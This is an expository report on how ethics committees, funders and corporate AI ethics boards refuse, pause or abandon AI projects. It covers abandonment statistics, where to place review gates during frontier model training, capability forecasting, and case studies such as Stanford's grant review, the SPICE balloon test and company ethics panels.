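# Deciding not to build: how review bodies stop AI projects before and during training

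## What a decision not to build is, and how often one is recorded

A decision not to build is an organisation's choice not to make a proposed technical system, or to stop work on it partway. Ethics committees make such decisions about medical studies, funders about projects they might pay for, and companies about their own products. In artificial intelligence, an organisation can make this choice before anyone has written code, while training a model, or years after people have started using the system.

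*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) uses "non-development" for an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, and "abandonment" for a decision to stop building or using one. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) calls both abandonment. The narrower meaning of abandonment is worth keeping because the two decisions have different consequences. Turning down a proposal means losing an opportunity, while switching off a working system can leave officials urgently looking for another way to do the same job.

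A review body is any group with the job of approving, refusing or halting a project, and it has options besides outright approval or refusal. An English research ethics committee refuses a study by giving it an "unfavourable opinion", which the Health Research Authority, the committees' parent body, reserves for serious ethical problems that the researchers have not resolved. Conditional approval depends on the researchers meeting set requirements. For example, the US federal regulations published online in the eCFR allow an ethics board to require changes to a study before approving it. A pause is a temporary halt, with or without stated conditions for resuming. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training in 2026. Abandonment is meant to be permanent, as when Twitter gave up its algorithm for cropping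 users' pictures after users began testing it for racial bias.

### How developers make a frontier model, and who can stop them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The data, staff and computing power for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers first collect and filter huge amounts of text, images and other material. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict that material, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights, when its predictions are wrong. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

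Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine. One of their main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good outputs and penalized for bad ones. Developers typically alternate between refining the model and testing it until it meets their specifications. A training run is one continuous stretch of fitting a model with a planned amount of computing power.

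The company then combines the model with filters, tools and an interface. It can use this system internally, and it can also release it, either through a service it controls or as weights that anyone may download. Nobody can recall downloadable weights, so a decision to stop an open model would accomplish little after its release.

A gate is a point in this sequence that a project may not pass without approval, and the choice made there is a go/no-go decision. Several kinds of review body can make it. Research ethics committees vet studies on people. England has 64 of them, with 883 members in total, and at least a third of each committee must be lay people. Funders' panels decide whether a project gets money. Companies also have their own committees. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published safety rules, a group of its leaders recommends safeguards, top management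 accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Regulators and courts often act late. The US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition, but only after the company had deployed it.

Any of these bodies can be captured, meaning it comes to serve those it reviews instead of those it should protect. A captured committee may still meet, vote and keep minutes, so its paperwork alone will not reveal the problem.

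### Counting the stops

The published refusal rate for medical research in England is low. Between April 2023 and March 2024, the Health Research Authority's committees gave 608 drug trials a provisional opinion, the only verdict open to them when they first review such a trial. They later approved 574 of these (94%) and refused 27 (4%). Of the other studies that went before a full committee, 70% also got a provisional opinion at first, meaning that the committee wanted changes or more information. These committees mostly alter projects. The 4% refusal rate is hard to interpret on its own, because applicants may be careful, researchers may never submit their worst ideas, or reviewers may be lenient.

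Researchers on AI have no such register of proposals, only lists of systems that attracted attention and then stopped. Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2022) covers one group of these, the computer systems that governments use to help or replace human decision-makers. Carnegie UK found 61 cases in which governments in Australia, Canada, Europe and elsewhere had cancelled one.

Chappidi and Singh set out to learn why organisations stop, including those that stop early. They began with a search of academic papers, civil society material, journalism and industry reports, which turned up 48 relevant sources. Citations in those led to 32 more, and searches on particular themes to another 80. From this literature they drew six categories of reason:

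- Ethical concerns, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or misuse.
- Stakeholder feedback, whether the organisation asked for it or met it as protest, for example from employees who object to military contracts.
- Development lifecycle challenges, which are mostly technical: data that nobody can collect or label, a quantity that nobody can measure, a model that performs badly.
- Organisational dynamics, such as changed priorities or a project without a sponsor among the leadership.
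- Resource constraints, including money, chips, expertise and time.
- Legal and regulatory concerns, from data protection to liability.

The categories overlap, as Chappidi and Singh acknowledge. A dataset may be too small because nobody would pay for a bigger one.

Chappidi and Singh then looked for real cases in the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced list of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the column that records the owner's response for words like "suspension" and "scrapped", and found 143 entries. They discarded 52 because the incident did not concern an AI system or because the owner had only modified the system or brought it back. That left 91 abandonments between 2016 and 2025. In 77 of these (85%) the system was already in use. About 5% were abandoned as proposals and another 5% as pilots.

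The 91 entries are about 4% of the 2,109, but this is not the rate at which organisations give up on AI, because the entries are controversies, not projects. The search also depended on how contributors had filled in a single column.

To learn about projects that never make the news, Chappidi and Singh also ran an anonymous survey, recruiting through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops. Of 36 complete responses, 28 came from people who had worked on AI systems. These respondents described 12 abandoned systems, 5 that went ahead although the respondent thought they should not have, and 23 that they considered justified. Some of the abandoned projects were small, such as a tool to summarise notifications for software engineers. The closest to a frontier project was an in-house language model meant to compete with industry. Its developers gave up at the evaluation stage, and their reasons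 included too little data, weak performance, high costs and doubts about getting enough computing power. One of the 5 systems that went ahead was a tool for extracting details from leases. The respondent had warned that its output might include made-up details, but the client wanted an AI solution first.

The recorded reasons for stopping projects differ greatly between the two collections. A case can have several reasons, and the survey column includes the 5 systems that went ahead.

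| Reason | Database cases, paper's text (of 91) | Database cases, paper's summary table (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 | 45 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Development lifecycle challenges | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 | 10 | 9 |

Four of the six database counts differ between the paper's text and its table, and Chappidi and Singh do not explain why. For technical trouble, the table gives 23, which is the number of cases the text attributes specifically to poor model performance, so the table may show a subtotal by mistake. The only large difference is for organisational dynamics, between 3 and 10, and even 10 would put that category far behind ethics. In the survey column, the table counts one abandoned system with legal concerns,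 but the detailed answers in the appendix include two.

The main contrast still holds. Ethical concerns contributed to 89% of the database cases and 18% of the survey cases. All three of the survey's ethical cases are among the 12 abandoned systems, so ethical concerns contributed to a quarter of those. In one of the three, the respondent reported only a general concern about AI, without naming a specific risk.

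Much of the contrast probably comes from how cases entered each collection. A system gets into the repository because somebody has publicly complained about it, so an ethical concern is almost a condition of entry. Journalists and campaigners can see a biased output, but usually only insiders see a budget or a manager losing interest. But people who answer an open call on LinkedIn are not a representative sample, and 17 cases are very few. Respondents may also find it easier to tell a researcher that their project was too expensive than that it was unethical.

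The recorded reason can also depend on who gives it. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, objected that it produced misinformation. According to Chappidi and Singh, when Stanford took the model offline, the university's spokesperson cited only the cost of running it.

Even allowing for these biases, many AI projects stop for reasons unrelated to danger, so researchers judging whether safety review works cannot count every cancelled project as a success.

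Most of the surveyed projects were also stopped without anything like a review. Few respondents reported a formal process for deciding whether to build at all (Chappidi and Singh give no number), and most described no particular process at the level of the individual, the team or the organisation. One respondent called for "a centralized AI strategy". Published guidance offers little help, since toolkits for responsible AI tend to assume that the organisation has already decided to build. Skipping that decision can mean that a project is stopped later than it could have been. Two of the surveyed teams had no reliable set of correct answers against which to check their model. This problem concerns the data and the framing of the task, yet one team stopped only when retraining the model and the other only when evaluating it.

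### Stops that follow a public campaign

Johnson and colleagues studied abandonments that do make the news. They used incident databases, web searches and conversations with experts to assemble 40 campaigns against algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States, and drew up a timeline for each. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems by the time of the study and were still using the rest. This 60%, like the 4% above, is not a success rate. Johnson and colleagues favoured cases with plenty of public documentation, and they counted a product as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it, even if the vendor still sold it elsewhere, as with the policing software PredPol.

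They divide the process into six phases, which may repeat or be skipped. In discovery, people learn that a system exists or that it does harm. In diagnosis, people gather evidence by auditing the system's outputs or requesting official records. In dissemination, the complaint reaches a wider public. Dialogue begins when the owner responds, sometimes with a denial that it later withdraws. The fifth phase is a decision to repair the system, leave it alone or abandon it. In the last phase, death, the owner moves away from the system and the people it affected seek redress, mostly without success.

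How quickly a system was stopped depended heavily on who knew about it. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for over a year before the public heard of it. Oregon had been piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press published a story about it, and the state decided to halt the pilot two weeks later. Stopping a system through the courts often took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 in expert fees to reach a settlement. Some owners announced their plans in advance and dropped the system before it could hurt anyone.

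Every new policy that Johnson and colleagues found in connection with their cases banned the use of a technology rather than its development.

### Why refusals leave so little trace

A system that was never built causes no harm, so it doesn't appear in incident databases. Chappidi and Singh point out that, within organisations, abandoned projects receive fewer resources and less formal documentation, and practitioners remember them less readily. Their own respondents were more inclined to describe projects that had continued.

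Formal refusals often stay between the parties. A US rule, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, requires an ethics board that turns down a study to send its reasons in writing to the investigator and the institution, and to let the investigator reply. The notice is not addressed to the public. Companies and agencies that stop a project by choice are under even less pressure to explain why, and Johnson and colleagues found relatively few that had published a reason. They suspect that some had motives that never appeared in public sources, such as shareholder pressure or poor financial projections.

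Frontier developers are harder still to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how these companies build and test their most advanced models, and least about the systems they use only internally. Some of that secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but it also means that a company could train a model, find it alarming and shelve it without anyone outside learning of the decision. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, Li (2026) described the slowdown OpenAI announced in August 2026 as one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

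## Choosing when to review, from funding to the middle of training

When OpenAI announced its slowdown in August 2026, work on the model had already begun. A review body could have met earlier, before anyone had reserved chips for the project, or later, when the model was finished and ready for release. The timing matters because reviewers who meet later know more but can prevent less.

### Five places for a gate

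Before funding, reviewers have a proposal, a budget and the record of earlier models. The organisation has spent little beyond staff time on the proposal. The system can't yet hurt anyone, and if reviewers refuse the project, the organisation loses only the opportunity to build it. But the proposal may be too vague to judge, because the project team hasn't yet chosen its data or methods.

By the start of pretraining, the developer has settled the design, gathered the data and trained some small trial models. It has usually also committed to paying for chips, though it can often use them for something else. The project may already have done some harm, for instance by collecting private material. Some rules require a review at this point for any run whose planned computing power exceeds a set amount.

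During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Evaluators can test a checkpoint while the run continues or is paused. This is their first chance to examine the model itself, although an unrefined base model follows instructions badly and may look less capable than it is. Spending rises with every day of chip time. A thief could also steal the weights at this stage, and in reinforcement learning, a model that practises with software tools may affect real computers if its test environment is not fully isolated.

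By the time a model is ready for internal use, the developer has paid for nearly all of its training and can run the full set of tests on it. Employees may soon give the model access to the company's code and accounts, or use it to help build its successor. This review point is easy to miss because internal use has no launch date and outsiders rarely hear of it.

Before release, reviewers can consider the experience of the company's staff as well as test results. By then the company may have promised the product to customers, and a mistake can reach millions of people.

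### Early ignorance and late commitment

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this, and instead recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse and watching closely for errors. For a training run, that advice favours several reviews along the way over a single large one at the start or end.

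The opposing worry about late gates is that people will keep funding a project because they have already spent money on it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Barry Staw tested it in 1976 with 240 business students. Each student played a corporate financial officer who had to give research money to one of a company's two divisions, then learned how that division had performed and divided a further sum between the two (described in Schwenk, 1985, *The Manipulation of Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Creation of Commitment*).

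In Staw's experiment, half of the participants chose the division themselves, while the others read that a predecessor had chosen it. Some in each half then learned that the division had done well, and others that it had done badly. Participants then had $20 million to allocate. Those who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the averages in the other three groups were between $8 million and $10 million.

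Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people and found no escalation, as participants put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. The effect is probably real in some settings, but too unreliable to assume that every project leader will show it.

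*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) partly explains why people sometimes keep investing in failing projects. In three experiments, people responsible for a failing investment gave more credit than others did to information that favoured reinvesting, and this accounted for part of their extra spending. They did not search for flattering information any more than others did. If the same holds for AI developers, ordering more tests will not correct a project leader's bias, because the leader will still interpret the results.

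One remedy is to have different people make the first decision and the later ones. Most of the earlier evidence came from students, so Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions.

Even a perfectly rational manager also has more reason to continue at a late review, because stopping then saves less money. Suppose a run will cost $100 million and the company expects the model to earn $120 million. Before the run starts, an expected harm of more than $20 million would make it a bad bet. Once the company has spent $90 million, finishing costs only $10 million more, so the expected harm would have to exceed $110 million. The manager could therefore continue late in the run despite a warning that would have stopped the project at the start. The remedy is to ask the hardest questions before the money is spent.

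### Stanford's condition on grants

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) will not release grant money until researchers have completed an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, who designed the review and describe it in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), tied it to funding because nearly all researchers need money, while most AI research at the university never goes before an ethics board. US ethics boards look at risks to the people taking part in a study, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying its results.

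In a statement attached to their proposal, applicants describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and then explain which design choices will reduce them. Bernstein and colleagues added the requirement to explain design choices after early applicants named possible harms only to argue that they were unlikely.

HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a contrasting field. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel's chairs use the scores, which applicants never see, to pick out the proposals that need discussion. The panel then meets and either recommends funding or asks the applicants to respond. The chairs handle all later correspondence, partly to avoid conflict between panellists,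 whose comments are anonymous, and their colleagues. If repeated exchanges fail, the panel can recommend that HAI not fund the project. HAI makes the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and refused none. It sent back all 6 of the large ones and 10 of the 35 smaller ones, 3 of them more than once.

The exchanges changed some plans. One team wanted to build AI tutors and train them to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the tutors might learn to focus on the students who were easiest to retain and neglect those most likely to drop out. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them on diverse groups and work with experts on educational equity. Another team, led by the engineer Sarah Billington, planned buildings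 that sense how their occupants are doing. According to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021), the panel worried that employers could use the sensors to monitor staff. The team clarified its privacy safeguards and began considering new ways to anonymise the data.

Of the 35 researchers who led smaller projects, 23 answered a survey about the review. All respondents were willing to go through it again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. Among those whose proposals the panel had sent back, 67% said so. In interviews, researchers asked for more guidance. Bernstein and colleagues caution that they had not measured researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few had applied to this programme because of the review. The survey also recorded researchers' opinions of the process, not whether their projects did less harm.

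Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team planning an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised that someone could use it to find poisons. The researchers offered to monitor how people used the tool. The panel urged them to go further, so they consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. A review can therefore find a serious danger as early as the funding stage, even if it doesn't find a remedy.

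According to the 2024 account, when no feasible safeguard is enough, the panel explains its objection to the team and informs the funder. The account does not report how often this has happened. Margaret Levi, one of the review's founders, said in 2021 that it was not meant to limit research and that decisions were ultimately up to the individual researcher. The Stanford review is good evidence that a funder can make researchers think about harm early without losing much of their goodwill, but weak evidence that such a panel would turn down a project its university badly wanted.

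The number of proposals is another difficulty. David Magnus, another founder, said in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences article *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that the biggest challenge was making the review work for far more than 35 or 40 proposals.

### The SPICE balloon

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) placed a review in the middle of SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a university project for which it was the main funder. SPICE studied cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also wanted to fly a balloon one kilometre up and pump 150 litres of water to it through a hose. The water was harmless, and the engineers wanted to learn how a tethered balloon moves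 to improve their models of a much larger one.

EPSRC had agreed to pay for the project but made the outdoor test depend on a separate review, which it called a stage-gate. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, some of whom took part in the process, list its five criteria in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). The team had to:

- identify the main risks of the test and manage them to an acceptable level;
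- comply with the relevant regulations;
- communicate the nature and purpose of the project clearly, so as to inform a balanced debate;
- describe future applications and their effects, with a way of reviewing these as knowledge grew;
- find ways to understand what the public and other interested groups thought of those applications.

Only the first two concern the balloon flight itself, while the rest concern what it might lead to. An independent panel met in June 2011 and was satisfied with the team's answers on safety and regulation, but wanted more work on the wider questions.

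In September 2011 the team announced the test, and more than fifty organisations signed a petition against it. Many feared that even studying climate engineering would give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions. The funder postponed the flight for at least six months. The protest cannot have been the only reason, since the panel had already asked for more work in June.

In May 2012 Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, explained why the balloon flight had been cancelled. His explanation appeared in *Testbed news* (2012), a post on his personal blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer. Two of his three reasons were that no international agreement governed such research and that he felt even a harmless demonstration was premature. Many colleagues disagreed that it was premature. They argued that aircraft could already carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, so the balloon would not be what made climate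 engineering possible.

The second reason was a patent application for the delivery technology, filed before SPICE was proposed. The project team learned the details only a year into the work. Its members had all agreed not to profit from their results, so the application created a possible conflict of interest. They reported it to the research councils, which began an external investigation.

The third was time, because resolving these issues would take long discussions and the test was useful only while the rest of the project could still use its data. Watson concluded that postponing the test any further would amount to cancelling it.

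Watson wrote that all the project partners made the decision jointly. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* puts more emphasis on the funder, reporting a statement by the team that EPSRC had not given the go-ahead. Both accounts can be true, since the partners may have decided to cancel while they were still waiting for EPSRC's approval.

The stage-gate worked in one important respect, because it let the funder hold back the contested part without ending the rest. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, told The Engineer that almost all the other work was going ahead as normal (*Cancellation for field study in climate change project*). But asking about patents at the funding stage could have exposed the conflict a year earlier. The project also had a fixed end date, so what the funder presented as a pause gradually became a refusal on the merits, although nobody had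 formally made that decision.

### What developers can forecast before training

An early review would be far more useful if developers could tell reviewers what a model will be able to do. They can already predict a model's loss well. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and it falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that when model size and data are well matched, loss is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computing power cuts loss by about 11%. Developers can fit such a curve to small models and extend it to a large one. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

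Reviewers need to know about abilities, however, and they cannot tell from a loss figure whether a model can break into a computer network. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) predicted a large model's score on a particular test in two steps. It first predicted the model's loss on the correct answers, then used the relation between loss and accuracy in small models to convert that loss into a score. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions for two larger models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. The small models needed only 1% of the larger ones' computing power, so reviewers could reasonably require a forecast of this kind before any big run.

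Those four tests may have been unusually predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to the experimental setup could completely alter the trend.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains part of the difficulty. To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model must give the right option a higher probability than each of the wrong ones. Scaling laws predict fairly well how the probability of the right option will grow, but a forecaster must also predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

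Dangerous abilities are also hard to forecast because small models often lack them entirely. If a small model fails a hacking task 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 3%, and forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4. It used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success on most of a set of programming problems, and the predictions were good for most of the difficulty groups. But it left out the 15 hardest problems, which are the kind a safety reviewer would most like to know about.

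Reinforcement learning needs its own forecasts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), found that scores during this stage tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off. They fitted the curve to the earlier part of a run and correctly predicted the rest, up to 100,000 hours of chip time. The scores came from mathematics problems similar to those the model was practising on, so the method predicts progress at the trained task but not which other skills the model will pick up. It also needs data from the run itself, so it can inform a review during training but not the decision to begin.

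A forecast made before pretraining is therefore good enough to set expectations but too weak to clear a model as safe. It may be most useful as a written prediction, with a range, that reviewers can compare with later results. If the model exceeds that range on a dangerous skill, its developer understands the model less well than they thought, even if the skill is still modest.

### A gate schedule for one run

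The schedule below is for an imaginary model with 100 days of pretraining followed by 50 days of reinforcement learning. Pretraining starts on day 0.

| Gate | Day | What reviewers should have in front of them |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | −180 | Purpose, budget, likely harms, planned safeguards, patents and other financial interests |
| Start of pretraining | 0 | Forecasts with ranges, test results for the previous model, protection for the weights, a rehearsed way to stop |
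| Pretraining checkpoints | 25, 50, 75 | Loss compared with the forecast, short ability tests on a quickly refined copy |
| Start of reinforcement learning | 100 | Fuller tests of the base model, a list of the tools and networks the model will be able to reach |
| Reinforcement learning checkpoints | 110, 120, 130, 140 | Tests of dangerous abilities, logs of what the model did with its tools |
| Internal use | 150 | The full set of tests, the accounts and code that staff want to open to the model |
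| Release | 200 | Problems found in internal use, tests of the safeguards, and for downloadable weights, tests with the safeguards removed |

The checkpoints are closer together in reinforcement learning because the model is then acting as well as predicting, and because skills that follow an S-shaped curve can improve quickly after a slow start. A real schedule should be based on the amount of computation used rather than on days, since faults interrupt long runs and a developer may add chips halfway through.

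Project plans also need to leave time for reviews. Stanford's funder lengthened its grant process to make room for the panel, whereas the SPICE team ran out of time to do its balloon test while it was still worth doing. If a developer schedules its chips with no gaps between jobs, its reviewers may find, as SPICE's funder did, that a long postponement in effect cancels the work. The developer could instead schedule other work for the chips while a checkpoint is under review.

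If training continues during testing, the reviewers' information will be out of date when they receive it. Suppose the tests take four days. A dangerous skill that appears just after the day 110 checkpoint will not be tested until day 120, and the reviewers will not learn of it until day 124, after the model has trained with it for two weeks. Pausing at each checkpoint would cut this to ten days, but would stop training for a total of sixteen days over the four checkpoints.

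## Choosing who decides, and giving a company committee the power to refuse

Once a company has settled when to review a project, it must choose the reviewers and decide whether management may overrule them. An English research ethics committee gets its powers from outside rules, whereas a company writes the rules for its own committee and can usually change them.

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the choices for developers of the most advanced AI systems. They define an ethics board broadly, as a group meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, and treat it as a layer of protection on top of directors, risk managers and internal auditors. But teams that expect the board to catch mistakes may check their own work less thoroughly.

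### Advice or veto

An advisory committee makes a recommendation, and management decides, as under OpenAI's safety framework. A committee with a veto can stop the project itself.

Schuett and colleagues describe how a company could give an outside ethics board a veto. The board would be a separate legal entity, and a contract with the company would make its decisions binding, perhaps with penalties for ignoring them. The contract could also allow an override, for example if the company's directors reach the same voting majority as the ethics board. But the board still could not force the company to obey, because the company could go ahead and accept liability for breaking the contract. A company that expects to earn $500 million from a model might choose to pay a $50 million penalty.

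In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board. It can overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, but its binding powers don't extend to what Meta builds.

A committee of employees has no contract to enforce, and Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make its decisions legally binding. Management can still agree to let the committee's refusals stand, and staff will then treat them as final. This delegated veto can stop projects, but management can withdraw it at any time.

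Voting rules also affect whether a committee stops a project. In a committee of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but a majority of those present is only four if seven attend. Schuett and colleagues warn that a demanding majority or quorum (the minimum number who must take part) can bias a board towards inaction. If a project needs the committee's approval, inaction, such as a tied vote, stops it, but if the project proceeds unless the committee objects, a tie lets it through. Requiring approval is safer for a dangerous training run, though a few absent members could then hold up harmless work.

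### Who sits on the committee

Employees know how the company works and whom to ask for information. But management can disband their committee at will, and members who give unwelcome advice have little protection from reprisals. Outsiders can more easily put the public interest first, but they mostly see what the company shows them. The company can withhold information, delay it or bury the important part in a long document. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to check management's account against other sources, such as internal auditors, outside assessors and trusted employees. They also suggest letting some board members sit in on project meetings.

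The first appointments are the riskiest, because a bad choice can make the whole board fail. Schuett and colleagues favour a special committee to make them, after which the board should choose its own new members so that the company cannot gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. A member's vote on a project should never be grounds for removal.

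Funding can undermine independence too. Meta pays several years' money in advance into a trust, which funds the Oversight Board's $20 million annual budget. This makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling by cutting its budget, although Meta appoints the trustees.

Outside members also tend to have little time. Axon, an American company that makes Taser electroshock weapons and police body cameras, paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and the board met officially twice a year. Two meetings a year may be enough for a company that launches a few products annually, but in the imaginary schedule above, all 50 days of reinforcement learning could pass between meetings. Part-time outsiders could oversee that stage only if they could call emergency meetings themselves.

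### What the committee sees and what it may publish

A committee cannot refuse a project that nobody brings to it. Schuett and colleagues list duties a board might take on, including reviewing model releases and research publications, helping with risk assessments, and advising on partnerships with other companies or the military. The company must also decide who refers projects. If project leaders choose, they can leave out the ones they expect the committee to refuse. A safer rule names events that automatically trigger a referral, such as a training run above a set amount of computing power or a new use for something the committee has already reviewed.

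An advisory committee has no legal power to bind a company, but publishing its reasons can make its advice somewhat harder to ignore. Schuett and colleagues note that a company that ignores its board may also face public anger, board resignations, employees threatening to leave, and objections from shareholders. Most of these pressures work only if people outside the committee know what it advised.

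### Insiders at Google, Microsoft and IBM

In 2021 Reuters interviewed the people in charge of AI ethics at Microsoft, Google and IBM, and learned of several decisions the companies had not made public. Euronews published the story as *Voice mimicry and mind control*. Microsoft had set up its ethics committee in 2017, and Google and IBM had followed in 2018.

In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud business to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. The request went to a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers that reviews possible deals and is nicknamed "Lemonaid" by colleagues. In October the committee voted unanimously against the project. The system would have had to learn from past lending, and members concluded that it might repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

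Google had a commercial reason to say yes, since its cloud business expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. Lemonaid still extended its refusal to all deals involving creditworthiness until someone resolved the problem. It told the sales team that the business hoped to build such products once research on unfair bias had advanced enough. The decision was therefore a pause, but the condition for ending it was too vague for anyone to tell when Google had met it.

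Google's company-wide panel, the Advanced Technology Review Council, consisted of more than a dozen top executives and engineers. In 2020 it held back new services that infer people's emotions, partly because different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings. The following year a second cloud committee, "Iced Tea", began reviewing a service Google had offered since 2015, which sorted photographs of people by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.

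Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel, whose members include specialists in human rights, data science and engineering, considered software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample. The software could help people with impaired speech, but it could also produce fake recordings of politicians. The panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. In February 2021 Microsoft fully released the product, Custom Neural Voice, with restrictions. The company must verify that the person whose voice is copied has consented, and a team trained in its AI policy must approve each purchase.

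Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt face recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's board of about 20 department leaders refused. It decided that manual checks would do the job less intrusively, because nobody would keep the photographs for an AI database. Six months later, IBM announced that it was ending its face-recognition service.

These accounts come from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had reason to choose flattering examples. They did not say how many projects the panels had approved or how often senior management had overruled them. Campaigners told Reuters that such committees cannot be truly independent and that competition limits what they disclose. The lending refusal took almost a year to become public, which supports the claim about disclosure.

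Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had split up its Responsible Innovation team, whose founder had explained the emotion decision to Reuters, and had moved most of the staff into its trust and safety division. It is unclear whether the Lemonaid and Iced Tea panels survived the change. Microsoft still described sensitive-uses reviews in its 2025 report on responsible AI, and IBM still had an AI ethics board that year.

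### Google's outside council

Google also tried appointing outsiders. In 2019 it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. According to Schuett and colleagues, two of the appointments were controversial and led to petitions inside the company. One group of employees published its objections under the name Googlers Against Transphobia. Another appointee, Alessandro Acquisti, announced on Twitter that he would not serve. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it.

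The council ended before it could review anything, so its failure is weak evidence about whether outsiders give good advice. It does support Schuett and colleagues' warning about first appointments, because Google had chosen all eight members itself and could end the council when that choice caused trouble.

### Axon and face recognition

Axon's outside board lasted much longer and took positions on particular products. When the board began in 2018, Axon was considering adding face recognition to police body cameras, as Segarra (2018) reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*. More than 40 groups wrote to the board before its first meeting. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the meetings, did research and wrote up the conclusions. The centre's founder, Barry Friedman, was an original member of the board and later chaired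 it.

After a year of work, Axon's AI ethics board advised against using face recognition on body cameras. The Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* gives two reasons. The technology was not yet reliable enough for this use, and there was evidence that it performed unequally across races, ethnicities and genders. The board asked Axon to commit to not developing products that match faces to identities, and Axon agreed.

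Axon gave up little at the time by making the promise. Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras* notes that Axon had told the board it was not working on any such product. The board also endorsed a related tool Axon was developing, which blurs recurring faces so that police can make footage public. On another occasion, Axon withdrew software for collecting social media data after the board objected.

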